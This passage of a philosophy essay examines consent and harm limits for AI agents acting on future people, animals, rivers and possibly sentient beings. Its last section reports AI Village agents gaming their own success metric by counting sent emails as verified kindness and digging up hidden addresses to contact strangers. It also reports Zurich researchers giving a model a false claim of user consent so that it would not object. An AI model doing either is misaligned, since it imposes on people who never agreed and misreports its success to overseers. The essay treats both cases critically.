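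The comparison leaves out a difference in timing. The person who proposes gives up some privacy before the partner moves in, while the son's waiver comes decades after his mother's decision. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, argues that agreement given afterwards cannot count as consent. A right protects people from incursions only if others must get permission first. Someone who takes a bicycle without asking has stolen it, even if the owner later forgives him and lets him keep it. Similarly, the son can decide that he has no complaint against his mother, but he cannot have permitted anything before he was conceived.

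Parfit is more cautious about depletion. People born into the depleted world might be glad to be alive and waive their rights, but he says we cannot assume that all of them would. Even if 99 in 100 did, they could not waive the rights of the other one. People can also be glad to be alive without approving of everything that led to it. For example, someone made ill by buried waste may love her life and still blame the company that buried it.

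### Gunderson's case against the substitutes

Gunderson discusses germ-line engineering, which makes genetic changes that a person's descendants inherit. Some critics object that future generations have not consented to it. He thinks this objection is confused, because people who do not yet exist can neither give consent nor fail to give it.

Gunderson also rejects the substitutes for actual consent. He argues that we cannot coherently say what people who do not yet exist would agree to now, whereas doctors can often predict what an unconscious patient would agree to because they know her values or her culture. What future people would say once they exist is again only later approval. Substituted judgment also fails, he argues, because future people have never been competent. A proxy could act in their best interests, but then consent plays no part.

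Presuming consent looks more promising for things that almost everyone values, such as intelligence or a good memory. Gunderson replies that we can always imagine someone who would reject them. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, for example, noted that a good memory can be a curse for people who need to forget something.

This last argument is too quick, because we can also imagine an unconscious patient who would refuse a transfusion, yet Gunderson accepts that doctors can reasonably predict what most patients want. The bigger difficulty is that emergency rules allow presumed consent only for acts that serve the person affected, whereas cheap waste disposal serves the people who save money now. Very general evidence is enough to conclude that people in 2150 will not want to be poisoned, which is a reason to protect them rather than to presume they would accept the risk.

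Gunderson also argues that if future people cannot consent, they have no right against being treated without their consent. This argument covers only that right, which is defined in terms of consent. It does not rule out others, such as a right not to be poisoned, so an agent should not conclude that it may treat future people however it likes. Gunderson would replace the appeal to consent with respect for moral agency, the ability to reason about right and wrong and act accordingly. People now should leave their successors with this ability, whatever they turn out to want. Genetic changes that deadened empathy would fail this test, and so presumably would pollution that damages children's brains.

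### Benefits nobody asked for

Perhaps a policy that harms future people can be justified without their consent if they owe their existence to it. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit considers a surgeon who saves an unconscious patient from blindness but leaves a scar on her face. The surgeon cannot ask her, knows that the operation will not leave her worse off overall, and deserves no blame. Nobody can consult future people either. The same defence might seem to apply to an energy policy that will kill some of them in a radiation leak, if they would not have existed without it.

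Parfit doubts that being brought into existence is a benefit that can compensate people for anything, including a leak caused by a risky policy. We could also have chosen a safe policy and had different descendants, who would have escaped the leak.

In 1999 the philosopher Seana Shiffrin gave another reason to reject the comparison. In her example, a rich man wants to share his fortune with people on a nearby island but has no way to contact them. He drops gold bars from a plane, taking care to avoid people, but one of them breaks a man's arm. The injured man may admit that he is better off overall, since the bar is worth millions, but Shiffrin thinks the donor has still wronged him. Unlike the surgeon, who caused a harm to prevent a greater one, the donor caused a harm to provide what Shiffrin calls a pure benefit, meaning one that the islander would not have been harmed by lacking. She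 holds that someone may often impose a harm without consent to prevent a greater harm, but usually not to provide a pure benefit.

Nobody suffers from not being born, so existence is at most a pure benefit. On Shiffrin's view, giving people life does not excuse exposing them to radiation. Her account of harm also avoids the non-identity problem, because conditions such as pain, disability and early death count as harms regardless of how the person would otherwise have fared.

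Shiffrin's principle awkwardly implies that all parents expose their children to such harms for the sake of a pure benefit. She accepts that having children is less innocent than people suppose, but does not conclude that it is always wrong. Many people will see this implication as a reason to doubt her principle. The principle is easier to accept for an AI agent, because the agent can usually provide a benefit more safely or leave people alone.

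### Claims that go with a position

The philosopher Rahul Kumar tries to show that depletion wrongs the people born after it. *Navigating Nonidentity* (Martin, 2024) explains Kumar's approach, which builds on Scanlon's test of what people could reasonably reject. Kumar argues that we can work out what an employer owes an employee without knowing who either of them is, and that we can do the same for what we owe to whoever will live in the further future. Anyone born into the depleted world fits that description, so she can say that we wronged her, even though no other policy would have been better for her.

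Kumar also considers a couple whose doctors advise them to take a drug for six months before conceiving, to avoid a risk of severe birth defects. The couple ignore the advice and have a healthy child. Kumar thinks they still put their child at risk, because risk depends on what people can know when they act, and at that point the couple know their child only by a general description.

Martin thinks this approach fails however it is interpreted. If the complaint belongs to a type of person, it belongs to nobody, because only actual people have reasons to object. If it belongs to a particular person, she is complaining about something that did not leave her worse off. Martin gives the example of choosing between treatment programmes A and B, which suit different patients. A works better but costs more. Someone speaking for "future patients" in general might object to B because patients do better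 under A. But a patient whom only B can help wants B, and the general description leaves out her interest.

The general description would be fair if nobody yet knew which treatment suited whom, because each sick person might end up in either programme. Martin denies that this defends Kumar's view, because there is no one for whom both the depleted world and the conserved one are possible.

This seems right about complaints of the form "people like me would have been better off". It does not apply to a complaint such as "you buried something that poisons whoever lives here", which doesn't depend on a comparison with another life. Martin sets these complaints aside as a different view. They are more useful for harm limits, because a designer doesn't need to know who will be affected to specify what nobody should have to suffer.

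### Poison in the ground

Many acts that harm future people do not raise the non-identity problem. In Parfit's example, someone leaves broken glass in a wood and it wounds a child a hundred years later. If he had buried the glass safely, the same child would have walked through the wood unharmed. It makes no difference that the child did not exist when he left the glass there.

Suppose the building agent can pay £1,000 to have old lead-painted debris buried under the courtyard, or £8,000 to have it disposed of safely. If the agent has it buried, a child who digs there in fifty years may be poisoned, and would have been fine if the agent had chosen safe disposal. The choice might also change who is born by then, in ways that nobody could trace. Parfit thinks we can ignore effects on identity that we cannot predict.

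An agent should assess two parts of a plan separately if it could carry out one without the other. Suppose it buries the debris while converting the block into family homes. The children living there would not have been born without the conversion, but the agent could have converted the block without burying the debris, so it cannot use their existence to excuse the burial. Parfit's energy policy is harder to divide, because the cheap energy that creates the danger also changes who is born.

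The agent also should not give a harm less weight just because it is far in the future. Parfit calculates that with a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, one death next year would count for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. If the debris is less likely to hurt anyone after a century because the lead will be gone, the agent can still take that into account.

### Commissioners for people not yet born

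Some countries have appointed officials to speak for future generations:

| Office | Main powers | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations, created in 2001 | It could demand information and ask for time to give an opinion on a bill, which could delay the vote | Parliament appointed no successor when the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, and later abolished the post |
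| Hungary's Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations, in office from 2008 | The commissioner could investigate complaints, call on polluters to stop and go to court | A new constitutional order merged the post into a single ombudsman's office in 2012, leaving a deputy with weaker powers |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner, in office from 2016 | The commissioner advises and reviews public bodies, which need a good reason to reject a recommendation, but cannot block a decision | A second commissioner took over in 2023 |

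Members of Israel's parliament complained about the commission's cost and its interference in their work. Hungary's government was reorganising all of its ombudsmen, so it may not have objected to this one in particular. The two offices with more power to obstruct lost that power within a few years, but three cases are too few to show that parliaments remove any office that obstructs them.

The Welsh commissioner's advice may still have had some effect. In 2019 the First Minister cancelled a motorway near Newport that the commissioner had opposed, though he gave its cost and environmental damage as his reasons.

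None of these officials could consent to harm on behalf of future people. They could investigate, advise and sometimes cause delays. These limited powers are appropriate because future people did not choose their representatives. If a commissioner could also waive future people's protections, a government that wanted to bury its waste cheaply could use the commissioner's consent to justify doing so.

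### Negotiating with an imaginary future

Economists in Japan have tested whether a representative for the future changes what a group decides. In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) analysed the choices of 180 students at Kochi University of Technology. They arranged the students in 12 chains of five "generations", with three students in each. Each generation had ten minutes to choose between two options and divide the money.

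In the first generation, option A paid 3,600 yen and option B paid 2,700. If a group chose A, both options paid 900 yen less for the next group. If it chose B, the next group faced the same choice. Five groups that all chose B would each get 2,700 yen, or 13,500 in total. If they all chose A, they would get 3,600, 2,700, 1,800, 900 and nothing, or 9,000 in total.

In seven of the chains, the researchers told one student in each group to negotiate on behalf of later groups. The other five chains had no such negotiator.

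| | No negotiator for the future | With a negotiator |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that chose B | 7 of 25 (28%) | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Groups that chose B when all three members were prosocial | 7 of 16 | 8 of 14 |
| Groups that chose B when at least one member was not | 0 of 9 | 13 of 21 |

Students counted as "prosocial" if their answers to a questionnaire showed concern for other people's outcomes. The negotiator seems to have mattered most in groups where not everyone was prosocial. In groups with a negotiator, 54 per cent of the other members supported B at the end, compared with 28 per cent of students in groups without one.

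The negotiators had a conflict of interest because they received a share of their own group's earnings. Even so, 23 of the 33 whose final views the researchers could classify supported B. The other ten supported A, which is a reason not to give such negotiators the power to consent for others.

The 60 group decisions were not independent, because groups could see earlier choices in their chain on a whiteboard. This makes the result less secure than the number of decisions might suggest. Among the first groups in each chain, which had no earlier choices to see, five of seven chose B with a negotiator and one of five did so without. The difference is in the same direction, but the numbers are very small. Kamijo and colleagues also acknowledge that Japanese students may have felt pressure to do what their professors seemed to want, and that the students could see members of later groups in the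 waiting room.

Repeats elsewhere have had mixed results. When researchers ran the game with members of the public in Bangladesh, rural groups chose the sustainable option much more often than urban ones, and adding an imaginary future generation did not make the urban groups choose it more often. In Nepal, discussion changed some urban participants' minds, but not in favour of later generations.

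The method has also been used outside the laboratory. *Future Design* (Saijo, 2019) describes its first practical use in the Japanese town of Yahaba. Saijo recalls learning, after proposing the idea, that the Iroquois had considered decisions from the perspective of the seventh generation to come. *Consumers' values and preferences for long-term policies in multifaceted rice production* (Nakagawa, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) applied the perspective of people in 2050 to rice policy.

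The laboratory game lacks the hardest features of the problem. The later groups were students who already existed and would exist whichever option the earlier groups chose. The researchers could have asked them what they wanted, and the answer was fairly obvious, since they were playing for money. The experiments suggest that a negotiator can make a group pay more attention to absent people, but do not show that the negotiator knows what those people would permit.

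### Limits for people without names

For future people, a designer can attach a harm limit to a position instead of an individual, such as "a child living on the ground floor in 2080":

expected shortfall below F, caused by the agent, for whoever occupies position k, ≤ L, for every position k

F is a minimum that nobody should fall below, such as being free of lead poisoning, and L is the limit on a person's expected shortfall below F. Suppose lead poisoning would put a child 20 points below F, and L is 0.01. If burying the debris gives the child a 1 in 200 chance of poisoning, the expected shortfall is 0.1, so the agent must not bury it. If safe disposal reduces the chance to 1 in 100,000, the expected shortfall is 0.0002, so the agent may go ahead. In both cases, the agent can decide without knowing who the child will be.

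An AI agent can infer what future people would consent to when a decision concerns needs that almost anyone will have, such as clean water, safe ground, a working mind and protection from early death. It cannot do this for limits that protect deep commitments, because it cannot know what people in 2080 will hold sacred. It can still leave them able to decide such things for themselves, for example by not signing a maintenance contract that lasts for a century.

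A minimum also does not rule out every bad policy. In one version of Depletion, later people are much better off than people now, but less well off than the different people who would have lived if the community had conserved its resources. Nobody falls below the minimum, and Parfit doubts that anyone has a right to more. The loss should count in the agent's task value, V(π), rather than in a harm limit.

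The minimum needs an exception for cases where anyone who could occupy the position would fall below it. Parfit imagines a 14-year-old girl who will soon become sterile. The only child she could have would get a poor start in life but would have a life worth living, and he sees no objection to her having the child. An agent at a fertility clinic should not turn a couple away just because any child they could have would inherit a painful condition.

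Nobody is entitled to waive these limits in advance. If Kumar is right, the claim belongs to whoever will occupy the position, and that person does not exist yet. If Parfit is right that an act can be wrong without wronging anyone, there may be no right-holder who could release the agent. Present residents can accept risks to themselves, but even a unanimous vote of the forty owners could not permit lead in the ground for the children of 2080. Even parents have only limited authority over their existing children, and nobody has appointed the agent's user as guardian of future residents. A legislature may change the limit for everyone, but it has to justify the change as a rule rather than as consent given on behalf of the people who will live with the results.

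Future residents of a block can consent to what happens after they arrive. A tenant in 2080 could agree to let workers dig up old debris outside her window, as long as she knows it is there. If an agent has to leave something dangerous in the ground to prevent a worse disaster, it should record what it left, where and why, in a register that later residents can find.

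## Animals and other non-human beings

Unlike the children of 2080, a cat will never be able to speak for herself. Suppose the travelling owner left a cat in her flat, with a sitter who comes once a day. The plumber will frighten the cat, dust from the wall may settle on her fur, and she may slip out through the open door. The cat's behaviour shows quite clearly what she likes and dislikes, but it is less clear what that allows the agent to do.

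### Interests, preferences and permission

The cat has interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for her whether or not she understands why. If the dust contains lead, she has an interest in not licking it off. She also has preferences, which she shows by hiding from strangers and sleeping on the warm pipe. Her interests and preferences can conflict, as when she fights a vaccination that may save her life. Most writers on animal ethics accept that animals have both, but deny that they can authorise anything.

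Pepper and Healey argue in *Interspecies Justice* that a dog cannot consent to a walk because she lacks the intention to give permission. To consent, one must know that one has a right and can waive it, and mean to do so. The usual explanation is that animals cannot be well enough informed, but Pepper and Healey think this is wrong about simple matters, since a dog knows what a walk is. The philosopher Mark Rowlands had suggested that a dog who jumps up at the offer of a walk is consenting, and that she withdraws her consent if she sits down when she feels the heat outside. Pepper and Healey reply that this confuses wanting with permitting. A patient may hope that the surgeon will operate and still refuse for religious reasons, and the surgeon must then not operate.

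Arnason (2020), in *The Emergence and Development of Animal Research Ethics*, rejects the view that animals' inability to consent rules out all research on them. If the purpose of requiring consent is to respect autonomy, the requirement does not apply to animals. As with future people, animals' other rights, such as a right not to suffer needlessly, still apply.

Animals, like young children, can still assent or dissent. For Pepper and Healey, an animal assents when its behaviour shows that it willingly accepts something, and dissents when it struggles, hides or refuses to go along. Johnson (2023), in *A New Strategy for Animal Research*, distinguishes assent from acquiescence, which is cooperating without objecting and requires no understanding of what is coming.

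### What a cow will pay for a brush

Researchers can measure how much an animal wants something by making it harder to get. Animals in such tests have squeezed through narrow gaps, walked through water and put up with jets of air, according to *Natural Behaviour Is Not Enough*. The usual standard of comparison is food, because everyone agrees that it matters to the animal.

McConnachie, Smid and colleagues (2018), in *Cows are highly motivated to access a grooming substrate*, trained ten dairy cows to push open a weighted gate. The gate led to fresh feed, a mechanical brush for scratching, or an empty space. The researchers added weight until no cow could or would open the gate. The cows did not push significantly different weights for the brush and the feed, but they pushed significantly less for the empty space.

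This is good evidence that the brush matters to cows, but not that it matters as much as food. Some cows kept trying to open the gate after they had failed, so they may have been limited by strength rather than interest. If so, they might have wanted the feed much more than the brush and still stopped at the same weight. The cows had also gone only about an hour and a half without any feed (and 15 hours without fresh feed), and hungrier cows would presumably have wanted food more.

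The work can also be a reward in itself. *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* points out that an animal in a bare cage may enjoy pressing a lever because it has little else to do. Animals also can't work for things they have never come across. The mink in tests described in *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* had no experience of open water, so the researchers first gave each of them two days to explore it and the other options.

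An agent running a dairy barn could use such results to estimate how much taking the brush away would harm the cows, but not to determine whether a particular cow wants brushing now.

### A mat the dog can step off

Cooperative handling lets an animal express a choice at the time it is handled. In *Horses can learn to use symbols to communicate their preferences*, Mejdell, Buvik and colleagues (2016) taught all 23 horses in their study to use symbols to ask for a blanket on, a blanket off or no change. In other training, an animal stands on a mat to let a procedure begin and steps off to stop it.

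Wess (2021), in *Effect of cooperative care training on physiological parameters and compliance in dogs*, studied 40 pet dogs that each had two identical veterinary examinations, several months apart. Between the examinations, 22 of the dogs learned that people would handle them only while their front paws were on a mat. The other 18 practised unrelated exercises. The vet ended an examination early if the owner asked, or if the dog struggled or tried to escape three times during the same step.

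| | First examination ended early | Second examination ended early |
|---|---|---|
| 22 dogs trained with the mat | 5 | 12 |
| 18 other dogs | 4 | 2 |

The training did not make the dogs easier to examine, but the same figures might count as a success if the aim was to teach them that they could refuse. Alternatively, some dogs may have struggled because stepping off the mat, a signal that had always worked, suddenly did nothing. The vet did not know which dogs had been trained, and so ignored the mat. Owners were supposed to speak up when their dogs stepped off it, but only one asked to end the examination and two asked for breaks. Wess suggests that owners may have kept quiet because they thought a successful dog was one that got through the whole examination.

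*A Review on Mitigating Fear and Aggression in Dogs and Cats* therefore advises against using the mat for any procedure that must go ahead regardless. An agent controlling a machine that handles animals should likewise not teach them a stop signal that it will sometimes ignore.

Meier, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Physiological and Behavioral Stress Parameters in Trained Goats*, used a mat with eight goats, each of which had blood drawn 33 times. One goat walked onto the mat voluntarily on the first day the researchers assessed, and all eight did on the fifth. The goats' stress hormone levels did not rise over the months. But one goat gave 25 of the 35 kicks the researchers counted, and it resisted in some way on every day they assessed. An agent that looked only at the group's average would conclude that the goats did not mind. If each goat has its own harm limit, the agent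 has to consider each one separately.

The goats also had no way to respond to the experiment as a whole. To study how PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, pass from hay into milk, the researchers fed half the herd contaminated hay for several weeks. They saw no obvious damage to these goats' general health, but the goats gave less milk while eating the contaminated hay. A goat that willingly steps onto a mat for a food reward has not accepted any long-term effects of the hay.

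*What Would Miffy Do?* (Janssens, 2024) gives the more extreme example of chimpanzees who might happily do puzzles for treats without knowing that the researchers plan to kill them afterwards and study their brains.

### Whether welfare is enough

One response is to protect animals' welfare without considering whether they assent or dissent. Most research committees work roughly this way. They ask whether researchers can replace the animals, use fewer or hurt them less, and then weigh the remaining suffering against the expected benefits. On this approach, an animal's struggling matters as a sign of distress, which researchers should reduce if they can.

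A focus on welfare can also support much stricter protection. The philosopher Alasdair Cochrane argued in 2012 that animals have rights against being killed or made to suffer. But he argued that most have no interest in freedom for its own sake, because they cannot form and revise a plan of life. On his view, keeping a cat indoors wrongs her only if it makes her life worse in some other way.

In *Is There a Role for Assent or Dissent in Animal Research?*, Kantin and Wendler (2015) argue that researchers should consider any animal's dissent, and sometimes respect it, because of what it shows about the animal's welfare. They also think that at least chimpanzees can direct their own lives to some extent, and that researchers should therefore respect the dissent of such animals and seek their assent where possible.

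Pepper and Healey extend this second kind of reason to many more species, but they give an animal a right to decide a matter only if it has a strong enough interest in deciding it and is competent to do so. In their example, Dan invites a stray cat called Hubert indoors during a Canadian winter, but Hubert sometimes prefers to sit in the snow. Dan may not drag him in, even though Hubert might get frostbite or be hit by a car. But if a deadly virus is spreading among the local cats, Dan may catch Hubert and have him vaccinated, because Hubert cannot understand the danger.

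It is hard to say where Hubert's competence ends. He knows that snow is cold and that cars are frightening, but he understands his chances of being run over no better than he understands viruses. Perhaps his competence depends on whether he has experienced the danger. That would explain why the virus is different, but it would also mean letting him take any risk he had survived a few times.

Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka go further. They think many animals want a say in the general shape of their lives, including where they live and with whom, and that justice requires people to help them have it. They draw on the experience of people with severe intellectual disabilities, who can often make choices with the help of someone who knows them well. For example, a sanctuary could let a rescued goat spend time with two herds and see which one she stays with. The risk is that the helper both chooses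 the options and interprets the answer. Pepper and Healey support the general idea but complain that Donaldson and Kymlicka say little about exactly what it requires.

The disagreement between these writers and Cochrane often matters little in practice. An animal's control over what happens to it usually affects how it feels, so a careful defender of welfare will also avoid forcing frightened cats to do things. Pepper and Healey describe another cat, Sorensen, who needs an operation for a minor complaint but is terrified of the vet. They think it may be best to leave him alone because his distress would outweigh the benefit, and Cochrane could agree. The two views conflict only when overruling an animal would make its life better overall, as it might if Dan brought Hubert in from the snow. In such cases, Cochrane seems too quick to dismiss what Hubert wants, but nobody has shown that being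 in control is good for a cat apart from how it feels.

### Why a no can count for more than a yes

An animal needs to understand very little to object to a procedure. A goat that kicks only has to dislike what is happening to her now, but to consent she would also have to accept later effects she knows nothing about. People can also get an animal to cooperate with treats and training, or mistake fear for consent, since prey animals often freeze when frightened. Struggling is a more reliable sign of objection than cooperation is of consent, although the animal may be reacting to hunger or to a particular person instead of the procedure.

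Mistakes about assent and dissent also have different consequences. An agent that wrongly thinks an animal is refusing usually loses some time or has to find another method, but the animal suffers if the agent wrongly thinks it is willing.

In the formula for harm limits, an animal's assent should normally affect only cᵢ(a), the estimated harm, and should not add the act to Wᵢ, the set of acts validly agreed to. Pepper and Healey would make an exception for matters the animal understands, because they think its assent can then have the same effect as consent. That seems right for stroking a cat who has climbed onto someone's lap, since stroking has no hidden effects.

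Dissent should raise the agent's estimate of harm and make it look for an alternative. Johnson gives the example of laboratory rodents that struggle when researchers push a feeding tube down their throats to give them a drug. Researchers can offer the drug in an edible gel instead, which also avoids the risk of rupturing the animal's stomach. Training animals to accept the tube would be less of an improvement. Johnson warns that training can hide a welfare problem by removing the behaviour that would have revealed it.

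A serious benefit to the animal itself can justify overruling its dissent, as with Hubert's vaccination. Benefits to others are a weaker reason. Johnson thinks that if the animals in a study are bound to object at some point, as in most tests of poisons, that is a reason not to do the study. This would rule out a great deal of research, and a committee that weighs benefits would reply that patients will suffer as a result. But if there are limits on how much each animal may be harmed, the number of patients who would benefit is not enough by itself to justify the research.

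The owner's cat is an easier case. The agent can ask the sitter to shut her in the bedroom while the plumber works, even if she scratches at the door, because this keeps her away from the dust and the open stairwell. If the agent wanted to film her to advertise the building, her hiding under the bed should be enough reason not to.

### Guardians for animals and a river

Janssens, who has served on Dutch committees that review animal experiments, thinks that assent and dissent are too limited for complicated decisions, and proposes consent by proxy. The proxy would ask what the animal would choose if it understood everything at stake. Ideally, a proxy would know both the species and the individual animal, and have nothing to gain from the decision. Owners often do not meet this last condition. They may refuse an expensive treatment to save money, or prolong an animal's suffering because they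 cannot bear to lose it.

Janssens discusses how the philosopher Martha Nussbaum thought about neutering her cat. Nussbaum supposed the cat would probably like to have kittens. But a protective mother who knew her kittens might end up in a shelter would probably choose not to have them, so Nussbaum could imagine the cat agreeing to the operation.

Neutering a cat may well be the right decision, but saying that she would agree if she understood overcrowded shelters adds little to the case for it. A cat that understood them would be so different from the real one that nobody can say what else she would want. As with a young child, it is more honest to say that the owner is judging what is good for the cat and her possible kittens.

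Asking what an animal would say can still be useful. Janssens imagines asking rabbits to help test a vaccine against a deadly rabbit disease. They might accept a short, low-risk experiment followed by a long and peaceful life, but probably not an early death, and laboratories kill most of the animals they use. A committee that asked what the rabbits would say would probably approve fewer experiments. It should treat the answer as a reason to protect the rabbits, not as their permission.

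A guardian can also represent something that has no experiences. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person called Te Awa Tupua, as part of a settlement with the Māori tribes of the river, who regard it as an ancestor. Two people, one nominated by the tribes and one by the government, jointly speak for the river, promote its health and look after the parts of the riverbed that the government used to own. The law left existing private rights in place, so a hydroelectric scheme could keep diverting water from the headwaters.

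The law gives the guardians their authority and sets out the values they must uphold, including the bond between the river and its people, so they do not have to guess what the river wants. They are a little like the directors of a company, which is also a legal person without feelings. An agent planning to lay a pipe across the riverbed should therefore ask the guardians and the tribes rather than try to simulate the river's wishes. If the guardians refuse, the agent cannot substitute a prediction about the river for their permission.

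AI systems have already spoken on behalf of non-humans. In 2024 the Museum of Zoology in Cambridge let visitors chat with 13 of its specimens, including a dodo and a fin whale, through a system that answered in the first person. This is a pleasant way to teach people about animals, though none of the answers came from the animals themselves. If an agent used the same method to say that a living animal agreed to something, people might mistake the agent's writing for evidence about the animal.

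AI is more useful for measuring what animals do. In 2022 Elodie Briefer and colleagues trained a neural network on more than 7,000 calls from 411 pigs, and it distinguished calls made in good situations from those made in bad ones with about 92 per cent accuracy. People had decided beforehand which situations were good or bad for a pig, so the network learned to reproduce their judgements. Even so, it could alert a farmer to distress calls when nobody is there to hear them.

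### When nobody knows whether a being can feel

All of this assumes that the being can feel something. A robot vacuum cleaner backs away from walls without objecting to them. It is harder to be sure that a lobster in boiling water is not objecting.

In 2021 a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch reviewed more than 300 studies of octopuses, crabs, lobsters and related animals for the British government. The team concluded that there was enough evidence to treat these animals as sentient, and parliament included them in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. Under the act, a committee can report on how well a policy takes account of animals' welfare, and ministers have to respond.

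Birch set out a more general approach in his 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience*. A being is a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility that it can feel, which it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if that evidence is good enough to work out what might harm it and how to prevent that. Birch argues that society should then take precautions in proportion to the risk, and that panels of ordinary citizens, advised by experts, should decide what is proportionate. They would ask whether a precaution is acceptable in principle, does enough, goes no further than necessary, and is consistent with how society treats similar risks.

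An alternative is to multiply the harm by the probability that the being can feel it. Suppose that boiling a lobster alive would do 20 units of harm if it is sentient, and that the agent may cause an expected harm of at most 1. A 10 per cent probability of sentience gives an expected harm of 2, which rules out boiling the lobster, while a 1 per cent probability gives 0.2, which permits it. The answer therefore depends on a probability that nobody knows how to establish. Birch avoids this problem by asking whether the possibility of sentience is serious and what a reasonable precaution would be. An agent that orders supplies for a restaurant could recommend a device that stuns lobsters electrically before the cook kills them, without first settling whether they feel pain.

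AI systems raise a different difficulty, which Birch calls the gaming problem. Language models learn from human writing, including descriptions of pain and pleas for mercy, so they can produce convincing signs of feeling whether or not they feel anything. This problem does not arise when a dog steps off a mat during an examination, because the dog did not learn to do so by imitating people.

Precautions can still make sense if they impose little burden. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users. The company said it was highly uncertain whether the models had any moral status, but that the measure was little burden. Like the dog's mat, the ability provides a way out without anyone having to prove what the dog or the model experiences. But it does not make a model's agreement count as consent. A model's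 statement that it enjoys its work is weak evidence that it enjoys anything, because a developer can train it to say so.

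## What AI agents have done to people who were not asked

The agent that manages the flats is imaginary, but real AI agents have already acted on people who never agreed to deal with them. In one case the agents' goal was to be kind. In another, researchers told a language model that people had consented when they had not.

### Kindness by email

In AI Village, a project run by the non-profit Sage, several AI agents pursue a shared goal in public, each with its own computer and email account. On 22 December 2025 ten agents received a new goal, to do as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's page on the episode, reproduces the instructions, under which an act would count only if the agents got confirmation that the person appreciated it.

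Appreciation afterwards is not consent, but under this condition the recipients' responses at least affected the score. The agents soon switched to an easier condition, counting each thank-you email they sent to programmers, bloggers and teachers once they had checked that it had gone out. By the end of Christmas Eve they had counted 118 "verified" acts, and on Christmas Day they reached 157.

The agents had hardly any evidence that people appreciated the emails. Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, replied to point out a technical limitation, someone else sent detailed feedback, and the owner of a chair-caning business wrote back warmly. Most people did not answer, and the agents interpreted the silence optimistically and sent more emails.

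The agents could not have learned much from silence. Suppose an agent thinks a recipient is equally likely to be pleased or annoyed, and that 10 per cent of pleased people reply and 5 per cent of annoyed people complain. After hearing nothing, it should lower the chance that the person is pleased only from 50 to 49 per cent. One agent wrote "no reply needed" in its subject line, which made it less likely to get the confirmation it was supposed to collect.

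Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the story of the week on AI Digest, which carries a note that it may contain inaccuracies, but it can be checked against the project's logs. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, the software developer Willison (2025) searched those logs for an email to Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language. At 18:37 UTC on Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 reported that it had found Pike's address. Six minutes later it declared the act complete because its sent folder had grown from 58 emails to 59. This confirms that the agents measured their success by how many emails they sent, not by whether the recipients were pleased.

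The story seems to get the order of events wrong, though. In it, the agents find complaints from two other well-known programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, at 18:10 on Christmas Day. But according to the log, Opus did not write to van Rossum until 18:28, so he could not have complained yet. The story also quotes an agent saying that the complaints validated "Adam's new policy", which Binksmith did not announce until 26 December. The agents probably read the complaints that day, after he had told them to stop.

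Binksmith, whom Willison quotes, explained that the project changed the agents' prompt, partly because of Pike's angry public reaction. The new rule forbade emails to anyone who had not contacted the agents first. Later that day he also ruled out comments and code contributions on GitHub, where programmers share their work. After these changes, the agents wrote guides to "consent-centric kindness" and built a prototype web form where people could ask for help and so actually consent to it. The story's opening summary, by contrast, suggests that the agents changed course after hearing from the people they had annoyed.

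The project had already reported in November that its agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, most of them containing errors. Many never arrived because the agents had invented most of the addresses. Binksmith conceded that he and his colleagues should probably have changed the prompt then.

He also thought the emails wasted very little of anyone's time, which is probably true of each recipient. A harm limit that counted only lost time would have allowed all of them. But Pike resented being thanked by a machine, not losing the minute it took to read the email. An agent that had learned from human thank-you notes that people like receiving them would not have predicted this.

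The agents had evidence that they should have given more weight. Opus had found a way to get addresses that people had hidden from their profiles, and someone who hides an address probably doesn't want letters from strangers. There was also no emergency, so the usual grounds for presuming consent did not apply. Nobody can ask a stranger's permission to write without writing, which is a fair excuse for one person sending one letter but a much weaker one for ten agents working together to send hundreds.

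Willison thinks that contacting a stranger should remain a human decision. At first he thought changing the prompt was a poor remedy, because the project could have taken away the agents' email accounts instead. He then realised that an agent with a web browser could open a new account elsewhere, so it would still need the instruction.

### An experiment on people who wanted to argue

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 comments there that language models had written. They did not tell the forum's users, and its rules banned undisclosed AI comments. In some comments the model posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers first used another model to guess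 a user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from the user's posting history.

The instructions for that second model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and donated their data, so it need not worry about ethics or privacy. The only purpose of this statement seems to have been to stop the model from objecting, although there is no way to tell whether the model would have refused without it.

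Even if the claim of consent had been true, it would not have covered the whole experiment. A person who donates her old posts for analysis has not agreed to let a machine with an invented life story try to change her mind. The model also had no way to check the claim, which came from the party that wanted the work done. A building agent is in the same position when the landlord tells it that "all the tenants are fine with it", and it should ask to see what the tenants signed.

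The researchers, who remained anonymous, argued that asking for consent was impractical because people who know they are arguing with an AI respond differently. They said a person had checked every comment for harmful content before it was posted, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. According to their draft paper, the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones.

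The moderators replied that people came to the forum to talk to other people, not to take part in experiments. They added that OpenAI had studied persuasion using existing posts from the same forum, without experimenting on its users. Casey Fiesler, who studies research ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. She rejected the idea that deceiving an online community carries little risk.

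The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers in advance to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. At first it argued that stopping publication would be disproportionate, because it considered the risks minimal and the findings important. Reddit then banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. The university announced that it would review such studies more strictly.

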